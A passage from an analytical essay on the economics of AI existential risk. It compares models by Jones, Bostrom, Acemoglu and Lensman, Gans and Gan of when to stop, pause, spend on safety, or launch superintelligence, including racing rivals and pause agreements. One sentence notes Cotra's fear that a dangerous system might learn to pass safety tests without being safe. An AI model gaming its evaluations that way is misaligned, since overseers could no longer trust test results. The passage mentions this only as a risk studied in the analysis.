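A good argument supports the instinct. If a tenth of humanity dies, the survivors can have children and rebuild, but extinction leaves nobody to do so. Growiec and Prettner make the related point that reproduction protects humanity against individual deaths but not against everyone dying at once, so people may reasonably accept a higher risk for themselves than for the species.

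This matters most for the high cutoffs, which come from treating a death from AI as exactly as bad as a death from disease. Someone who considers extinction twice as bad as Jones's planner does would halve every cutoff in the table, lowering the 29% to 14.5%, which is below the AI researchers' mean estimate of the risk. Treating the deaths as equally bad is easier to defend on a strictly person-affecting view, which doesn't count the later generations that extinction would prevent.

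### Rivals instead of a planner

No single planner controls AI, and companies have weaker reasons to stop than a planner would. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress increases the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm with no active rival stops when profit growth from further progress no longer exceeds the hazard rate. In effect, it values a lost year at one year of profit, while Jones's planner values a lost year at six years of consumption. If the hazard is 1% a year, the firm continues as long as profit growth is above 1%, but the planner continues only if consumption growth is above 6%.

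Competition can take the technology further still. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they go at least as far as a monopolist would before stopping. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to stop in time if it stops first. They may also do so if each has too little trust that its rival is rational.

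Better monitoring doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make it more attractive to wait for the rival to stop first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also concludes that competitors always deploy AI earlier than a social planner would. Jones's cutoffs are therefore useful for judging what companies do but not for predicting it.

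### Spending on safety

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the planner has no way to make AI safer. In the later paper on spending, Jones assumed that AI development would continue and asked how much people should pay to reduce the danger. He started from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

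The baseline in the March 2025 version is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, Jones found that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with varying inputs, the average was 8.1% of GDP, although a third of the simulations justified no spending. These figures give no weight to future generations.

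The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. After allowing for discounting and ten years of ageing, Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption. Eliminating the whole avoidable risk of 0.5% is therefore worth 0.6 years of consumption, or 60% of one year's GDP in the model. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of the avoidable risk.

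The equation appears to weigh only one year of spending against the value of life, although the spending lasts ten years. If it counted all ten, even the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and optimal spending in the baseline would be zero. With a 5% risk of extinction instead of 1%, the same correction would leave optimal spending at about 8% of GDP a year. A selfish case for spending on that scale therefore requires a risk well above 1%, or more effective safety work than Jones assumed.

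His more modest proposal is easier to defend. In the lecture slides, Jones says that spending $100 billion a year on safety, about a third of 1% of US GDP, is easy to justify. Over a decade, that would cost each American about $3,000. At $10 million per life, it would be worth paying if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much the spending would reduce the risk, but the required reduction is small compared with most experts' estimates of the danger. Jones also notes that AI companies bear only part of the risk they create, and suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

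### Growth without AI, and time for safety work

Jones's stopping model also omits ordinary growth and the option to wait. Consumption stops growing when the planner switches AI off, so all future growth counts as a benefit of AI. Houlden assumed that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, and spread the extinction risk over the years AI runs. With almost logarithmic welfare, 10% growth with AI and a 1% hazard, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15. At a coefficient of 2, the planner would never start AI at any discount rate below about 7%, because people would get richer without it.

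Houlden also let the planner pause before using AI. In one version, AI would bring 30% growth, and a six-month pause would lower the yearly hazard from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare only when risk aversion was low, and even then only if the discount rate was low or the hazard fell to 0.9%. The largest gain was 3.27% of the discounted value of the future, while the losses in other cases were around 0.4%. A planner who thought the favourable cases reasonably likely could therefore justify the pause for a small and uncertain improvement in safety.

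The planner could also choose how long to pause. If the hazard falls by about 10% for each year of the pause, a five-year pause lowers it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. Houlden originally found that pausing was worthwhile only when safety improved quickly and either risk aversion or the discount rate was low.

A correction in August 2025 undermined that finding. The original code searched for a pause that was better than those of similar length, but didn't check whether it was the best overall. It could therefore select no pause when a short pause was worse than none but a longer one was better. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that were missing from the original table. It still assumes that the hazard falls simply because time passes, whereas Houlden expects a pause to make AI safer only if people also invest in safety research.

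## What a delay costs and what it buys

A pause would mean lost lives as well as lost growth. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could prevent those deaths, each year of delay would allow up to 62 million preventable deaths. But delay can also save lives if researchers use the time to make the system safer. About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million of them in expectation. If only people alive now count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

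If possible future people count too, a far smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify a delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes this impersonal view and supports very long delays if they make humanity safer. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes the person-affecting view, which counts only people alive now, and finds that waiting more than a few years is seldom worthwhile.

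### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* begins with an argument for haste. People might one day settle other star systems, and until they do, starlight that could support them goes to waste. Bostrom assumed that the local supercluster, a vast group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10 trillion stars and that each could support 10 billion people. On those numbers, every second of delay means the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives. Anyone who counts all those lives should, it seems, want technology to advance as fast as possible.

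The argument ends up favoring safety over speed because the stars will last so long. If they stay usable for a billion years, a year's delay wastes a billionth of what humanity could have, while extinction wastes all of it. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of the total, as much as 10 million years of delay would waste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom put the figure at over 10 million. He concluded that people who want to maximize total well-being should make reducing existential risk their first priority.

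Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argued in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that AI's benefits could justify its risks if the risks were negligible, and that developers should go slowly until they are.

The 10 million years is a rate for trading delay against risk, and nobody would need to wait that long. Suppose launching a superintelligence today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and safety work lowers that risk by a fifth each year, to 40% after one year and 32% after two. After about 83 years, waiting one more year would lower the risk by only about one in a billion, which would no longer outweigh the value lost by waiting.

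The impersonal view favours patience, but how much depends on how safe the world is without superintelligence. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the one-time risk of launching against the background risk that builds up while people wait. If war, pandemics and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would end those dangers, the best wait in the same example falls from 83 years to 21, leaving a risk from AI of about 0.4%. Binder was surprised how easily other inputs could make a risk of a few percent a rational gamble for humanity.

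### How a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

On the person-affecting view, what matters is how long and how well people alive now can expect to live. Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person has 40 years left. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, new medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

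If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years, a figure Bostrom has said he picked somewhat arbitrarily. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be two thirds. The LEAP panel expected rapid AI progress to add ten years to US life expectancy by 2100, and a gain of that size would justify a risk of up to 20% if people alive now received it. Superintelligence goes well beyond the panel's rapid scenario, so the panel's forecast does not refute the 1,400 years, but that assumption is far from ordinary medical forecasts.

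The calculation also gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. With a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the cutoff from 97% to 44%, much closer to Jones's 25% for a doubled life expectancy.

### The waiting rule

Developers can delay AI without giving it up. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who needs a dangerous operation. The patient could wait for a better surgeon, but might die first.

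The best waiting time depends on four quantities. Let p be the risk that a launch would kill everyone, r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that risk, m₀ the death rate before launch, and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. Waiting a little longer lowers the risk at a rate of r × p. Meanwhile, people die of ordinary causes at a rate of m₀, but they lose the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m₀ × (1 − p). Those who survive also get an extra year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400 of the long life, or m₁. People should therefore wait as long as:

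r × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p)

p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

In the example with a 50% starting risk, the risk falls by 20% a year, which is a continuous rate of −ln(0.8), or 0.223. The death rate m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%. The right-hand side is (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.223), or 9.8%, so developers should launch when the risk has fallen from 50% to 9.8%. This takes ln(0.5/0.098) / 0.223, or 7.3 years.

The formula in Bostrom's appendix also gives 7.3 years. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* don't include a 20% yearly fall in risk, but 7.3 lies between two of their figures for a 50% starting risk: 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 3.9 years if it falls by 50%.

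| Wait | People who die before launch | Risk at launch | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 years | 7% | 26% | 69% |
| 7.3 years | 17% | 9.8% | 75% |
| 12 years | 26% | 3.4% | 72% |
| 20 years | 39% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 28 years | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |

The last row shows why the two views conflict. Lowering the risk to 0.1% takes 28 years, and in this model half of the people alive today would have died by then. A person alive today is therefore no more likely to benefit than if developers had launched immediately at a 50% risk. On the impersonal view, waiting is far better because humanity almost certainly survives.

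However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old. With the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, the same rule gives a wait of about 12 years and a launch risk of about 3%. The exact wait would be a little shorter, because today's population will age while it waits. Even on a strictly person-affecting view, people should probably be willing to wait longer than Bostrom's tables suggest.

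The assumption that success brings 1,400 years of life matters much less here than it did for the 97% cutoff. With a death rate of 2.5%, the wait is 7.3 years under that assumption, 7.2 if success brings immortality, and 12.1 if it brings only 60 years of life. The speed of safety research matters more, as the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk |
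|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

When the starting risk is 50%, the wait is longest at a middling rate of progress. If safety research is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it lowers the risk by only 1% a year, a year's wait reduces a 50% risk by half a point, but ordinary deaths outweigh that gain with a loss of 1.25 points. Under the rule, it is then better to launch, even at a 50% risk of extinction. The impersonal view favors waiting, since even slow progress reduces the risk and humanity has the time. Nobody knows which of the rates in the table matches real safety research.

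The starting risk is also hard to get from surveys. When experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, they presumably allow for the safety work they expect. The rule's starting risk is the risk of launching a superintelligence with today's methods, which is probably higher. The 5% column is therefore the wrong one for someone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe this century.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

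Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences. Applying his formulas to the example with a 50% risk that falls by 20% a year gives these results:

| Assumptions | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 7.3 years | 9.8% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 7.8 years | 8.7% |
| And life after launch twice as good | 5.6 years | 14.3% |
| And mild risk aversion | 6.5 years | 11.6% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. The effect is small in this example but very large if safety research is slow. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

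A better life after launch shortens the wait, since people give up more by delaying. But even if life became infinitely better, the wait in the example would fall only to about 4.2 years, because a failed launch would destroy that life too. If the improvement is large, a higher discount rate can shorten the wait instead of lengthening it, since impatient people want the better life sooner. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life is no better after launch, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life is twice as good.

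Risk aversion here applies to years of life instead of income, so people are less willing to bet the years they already expect on a chance of many more. Bostrom uses a coefficient of 0.26, a typical value in health economics. A person with that coefficient would refuse a coin flip between doubling the value of their remaining life and dying immediately, but would accept if the chance of death were just under 40%. I suspect few people would accept even much better odds, which suggests that the model still understates how cautious people are.

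### Pausing once the system exists

In the calculations so far, the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it widely, because researchers could study the system itself and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

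If such a system existed today with a 50% risk, and the third stage reduced that risk by only 5% a year, the best pause would be 1.3 years. The first two stages would cut the risk to about 26%, and after that people would lose more by waiting than they gained. The best pause would be 3.6 months at a 5% starting risk and 6.3 years at 80%. Each of these pauses ends when one of the assumed stages ends, so their lengths mostly reflect Bostrom's guesses about when progress will slow. He gives reasons to expect a burst of progress, but no measurements of its size.

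The burst can also make it worth hurrying beforehand. Suppose the system is five years away, safety research lowers a 50% risk by only 5% a year until then, and developers could build it immediately. The model's best plan is to build it now and pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would get superintelligence five years sooner, at a launch risk of about 26% instead of 20%.

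This plan works only if developers actually pause before full deployment. A company can pause alone for as long as it leads its rivals, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. That might cover a 3.6-month pause, but a pause of 1.3 years would need an agreement between rivals or action by governments. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends. A temporary halt might also become permanent. His formulas leave out these risks, and he gives no probabilities for them.

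Safety tests let developers choose a launch date based on the results instead of fixing it in advance. Bostrom supposes that a system's true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%, and that its chance of failing each test equals its current risk. Passing a test at the very start would lower the average estimate to about 20%, and failing would raise it to about 80%. Developers could then launch the safer systems early and keep working on the others.

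Tests shorten some delays and lengthen others. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to just over 5 and lower the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk rises slightly. The model's results depend on the assumption that dangerous systems usually fail the tests. If a system has merely learned to pass them, as Cotra fears, passing would be much weaker evidence that it is safe.

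Medical progress without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful. If death rates fell to the level of healthy 20-year-olds before launch, the 1.3-year pause at a 50% risk would grow to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, and to almost 15 years at 1.5%. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that longevity research would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. The paper does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although this is one of the most important inputs.

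### Why the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch

An average of 40 remaining years hides large differences between people. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 20% a year, the best wait under the basic rule is about nine years for someone with 60 years left and just over two for someone with ten. A patient with two years left should want an immediate launch at any risk below about 69%, because they will probably die before the system becomes much safer.

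People whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch of advanced AI. Bostrom therefore expects an earlier launch to benefit the old, sick and poor more than it benefits people who are healthy and comfortable. A *prioritarian*, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, would usually choose an earlier date than someone who weighs everyone's interests equally.

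One view of a good life supports a later launch. If 70 years is a full life and later years add little, the old have already had most of what matters, and the young have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom replies that people undervalue later years because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure if the launch succeeds. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining years, but little evidence about whether they would risk everyone else's lives for more of them.

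### Killing 97% of people, or risking everyone

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the risk in his formula can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Like Jones's planner, the formula therefore treats a risk of extinction as no worse than the certain death of the same share of people. One reader showed that, at the 97% cutoff, the formula would justify killing 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The average person would get 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the present 40.

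Most people would find that deal monstrous. But it would leave 240 million survivors, so anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to a 97% risk of extinction. The reader concluded that if the deal is unacceptable, so is the risk.

Bostrom answered that the simple formula shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models add some of what it leaves out. That is fair, but his other two answers are weaker. He suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same, but developers who knowingly launch a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone are doing more than allowing progress. He also suggested that a lottery would leave people with very unequal lives, but it would be odd to prefer extinction because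 it treats everyone equally.

Another reader objected that failure could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in servitude. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%.

### Children, survival and consent

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in an impersonal analysis, which he had left for later. He would not endorse the person-affecting view as the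 whole truth, but thought it worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethics.

The balance between concern for children and concern for parents applies only to people who are already alive. Many people also hope for grandchildren who do not exist yet, and concern for older relatives does not offset that hope. Existing people can also want humanity to continue, so even a person-affecting view could count that wish.

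Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, went further and argued that the paper's assumptions should not guide a society's decisions. He wrote that earlier generations that reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. He also thought that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if only their current citizens mattered than as if all possible future people counted equally. Another participant cited a study in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

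Both sides could be right about public opinion, because people may care about future generations, but less than they care about people alive today. Even modest concern would lead them to accept a much longer delay. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, then in the worked example they would wait about 15 years instead of 7.3, and the risk at launch would fall from 9.8% to 1.7%.

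The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticized the choice of topic as well as the assumptions. He accused Bostrom of preparing a defence in advance, since Bostrom could answer any charge of reckless advice by saying he had only worked out what one view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if a disaster might come before the promised impersonal analysis. He was shocked that a leading writer on existential risk had made this argument, although *Astronomical Waste* had noted in 2003 that a person-affecting view emphasizes speed more.

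Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy on its own. But he also states, without that qualification, that the right analogy for developing superintelligence is surgery, not Russian roulette. A hurried reader could easily take that as advice. He is more careful in the abstract, where he states that the paper takes a person-affecting stance. The widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced that statement in its post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

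Häggström also feared that the paper would encourage Amodei to race ahead. That fear looks less justified now, because Amodei has since argued for slowing the improvement of frontier models.

Häggström's strongest objection is that nobody could refuse consent to the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population instead. Bostrom had told Kulveit that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, and that the real decision will probably not come from an ideally legitimate process. That defends the calculation, but it does not give a company or government the right to act on it. Age differences make the problem harder, because a launch date that suits a dying patient could expose a healthy 20-year-old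 to several times the risk they would choose.

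## How fast to go when nobody knows how well safety research works

Bostrom's waiting rule requires a figure for how quickly safety research lowers the risk, and nobody has measured one. The rule also assumes that all the danger comes from a single launch, while real developers release a series of increasingly powerful systems, each of which can do harm for as long as people use it. Economists have begun to model how fast to go under these conditions, and their answers depend heavily on how people would find out that a system is dangerous.

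### Danger from use and danger from advance

A system already in use could cause a catastrophe in any month it runs, so the total risk grows the longer it is used. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called this state risk. Building a stronger system adds what the book called step risk, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. Step risk depends on how far developers advance, and taking longer over the same advance does not reduce it.

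Suppose developers pass through three levels of capability. Each step up carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, and each month of use carries 0.5%. If they spend six months at each level, the risk from the steps adds up to 6% and the risk from use to 9%, or about 15% in total. If they spend a year at each level, the risk from the steps stays at 6% but the risk from use doubles to 18%, for a total of 24%. Going slower is safer only if the extra time lets researchers cut both risks by more than about 38%.

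### Waiting for good news

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Their example works like this:

1. The technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average.

2. When it arrives, every sector that uses the technology suffers yearly damage worth one to five times what the technology produces there. Half of these sectors cannot switch back.

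3. Each year without a disaster is good news. After 20 quiet years, the chance that one is still coming has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

4. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. The sectors with the least to lose go first.

If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Faster progress calls for slower adoption here because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. With a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage counts as about 71 times the first year's damage at 2.6% growth, but 500 times at 3.8%. The 60-year figure therefore depends on a growth rate just below the discount rate. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster progress justifies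 faster adoption instead.

Companies would adopt the technology too early, since they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping it out of the most vulnerable sectors until the danger looks small.

Their case for delay rests on the assumption that evidence arrives with time, even if nobody uses the technology. They defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans instead assumed that people discover harms only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

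Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 45% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 3 in each period it is used. Using it everywhere for the first period loses 0.35 on average, but shows whether it is harmful. People can then withdraw it if it is harmful and keep it if it is not. The 55% chance of gaining another 1 adds 0.55 on average, so the trial gains 0.2 overall. If people could not withdraw the technology, they would lose 0.7 on average over the two periods.

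A trial can make sense even when adoption is permanent. With a 35% chance of harm, the best choice in this example is to start in a little under half of the economy. Adopting everywhere at once would produce a loss on average, and nobody would learn anything without some adoption.

Gans's argument fits harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which depend on how people respond and may not show up in laboratory tests. It fits a loss of control over AI much less well, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe. Neither model covers how fast developers should build stronger systems, since both are about how a technology spreads through the economy.

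### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the development of the strongest systems. The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has listed four ways to pace AI companies:

- Pause improvements to the strongest models for a time and use all computing power to serve customers.
- Reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%.
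- Make companies do their AI research with older models, for example ones from nine months earlier.
- Limit the existential risk that each company may create, for example to 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

The scenario's main numbers are the group's judgements, not measurements. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, on the way. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. If the leading country halted, a rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan notes that others put the danger much lower, at 25% in one group's forecast and 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

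At full speed, the company in the model spends 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 45% on customers and 5% on safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which also protects against every later system:

monthly danger = (danger from use + danger per step × speed) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of danger. To estimate how fast S grows, Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect as the fall from 75% to 40%. On that assumption, a month of safety research at the usual scale removes 8.3% of all later danger, and a year removes 64%. The yearly figure is toward the optimistic end of the 1% to 90% range in Bostrom's tables, and it comes from one group's guess about one policy.

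If safety research achieved nothing, some forms of pacing would do harm. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, with 7.7% left for capability research, would stretch the 18 months to 30 and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. But pausing for the first 12 months would lower the chance by 4.7 points even if nobody learned anything, because the company would resume with more computing power and pass through the most dangerous stages faster. That benefit could disappear if very fast progress is more dangerous than the model assumes.

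A regulator in this scenario makes two promises. The monthly danger must never exceed 4.9%, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, so that the rival cannot overtake. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's monthly danger would be 57 times the ceiling, and a catastrophe would follow after about 11 days on average. The danger must be halved 5.8 times to bring it under the ceiling. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

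### Learn first, then replay

Under Gan's proposed policy, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for the first year and does not advance capability. Its computing power quadruples over that year, so it can then follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the other seven-eighths for safety. It reaches every milestone exactly a year later than it would have on the original schedule.

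Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At the full assumed productivity, the policy leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At 69% of that productivity, the policy's risk rises to 8%. If research were half as productive as assumed, going at full speed would carry a 94% risk.

Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, but the five-year loss is small because services in the model become far more valuable later. If the full-speed path took 36 months instead of 18, they would lose 43%. If research is as productive as assumed, a milder version is possible, in which the company would study safety for seven and a half months and continue to serve customers afterwards. This would leave an 8% risk, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year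 value.

Gan does not adjust these losses for the chance that a catastrophe ends the services. With a 75% risk at full speed, the adjustment clearly favors the stricter policy, which would deliver about 80% of the services expected from a safe full-speed path, while full speed would deliver at most about 30%. With a 5% risk, full speed would deliver at least 95% and the policy at most 87%. Someone who accepts the 5% estimate would have to justify the policy by the harm that a catastrophe does to people, since customers could expect fewer services under it.

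The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Another month is worthwhile as long as:

share of later danger removed × danger still ahead > danger of using the current system for a month

This weighs the same things as Bostrom's rule. At the start, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, so the left side is 0.086 × 1.39 = 0.119, while the right side is 0.002. Near the end, the current system is very dangerous and less danger lies ahead, so after month 15.9 another month of pause does more harm than good. That date moves to month 16.7 if the company switches its capability research to safety during the pause, and to month 14.8 if it gives all its computing power to customers. These dates assume that the company keeps its newest system running. If it could safely go back to an older one, a late pause would be less dangerous.

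Learning early also works only if the lessons still apply to stronger systems. If half the knowledge became useless, the learn-first policy would need safety research to be about 7% more productive than assumed. Bostrom expected a late burst of safety progress, which would favour a later pause. Gan tested a case in which research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge is lost. The best 12-month pause then starts in month 9, but it still leaves a 27% risk, only slightly below the 30% from pausing immediately.

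The monthly ceiling is weak protection because it still allows a high total risk. A 4.9% risk each month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month, for each of three companies, would allow about 59% over the same period. The learn-first policy does much better because its monthly risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

A ceiling can even raise the total risk. Gan modelled a company that slows down just enough to comply, and set the danger so that full speed always carried a 75% risk of catastrophe. When safety research was a quarter as productive as assumed, the company fell 52 months behind schedule and the chance of catastrophe rose by 20 percentage points. In the same case, minimum shares of computing power lowered the chance by 15 points. They also fix the dates in advance, which suits a regulator who fears that safety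 research may be weak.

### When a rival keeps racing

These calculations treat the rival only as a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and creates dangers of its own. At first, the rival gets 81% of its progress from methods that spread from the leader. That source runs out as the gap closes, so the rival would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped.

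| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends all danger | Chance if both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader follows a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader does research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Leader limits capability research to 5% and gives safety 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months to study safety | 29% | 94% |
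| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65% when the rival is ignored, but raises the total danger from 80% to 97% once the rival is included. The ceiling slows the leader in the last and most dangerous months, so the rival draws level and the world has two highly dangerous systems for longer. A government that judged the ceiling only by its domestic effect would wrongly conclude that it reduces the total danger.

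In the middle column, Gan assumes that whichever country finishes first can also make the other's AI safe, perhaps by defending against it. Most of the benefit of pausing depends on this assumption. Without it, a year's pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk, hardly better than the 29% if the leader pauses alone. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer without handing the lead to the rival. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a country that cheats could advance. The rival would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two years, so inspectors would have less time to detect later cheating.

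Gan estimated how long a pause could last with both countries still finding enough monitoring worth its cost. With invented values for winning, losing and cooperating, the estimate is 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement. If the countries also verified that both were doing the same safety research, the pause could last 25.5 months. A rival with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. A pause that long would require far cheaper monitoring or much larger gains from cooperation than in this example.

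Replacing the invented risks with those of the scenario also changes the result. Racing from the start then carries an 80% risk, so a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to restart. The rival would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it. An agreement becomes workable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and it stops being workable after month 10.4.

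### Dangers that have nothing to do with AI

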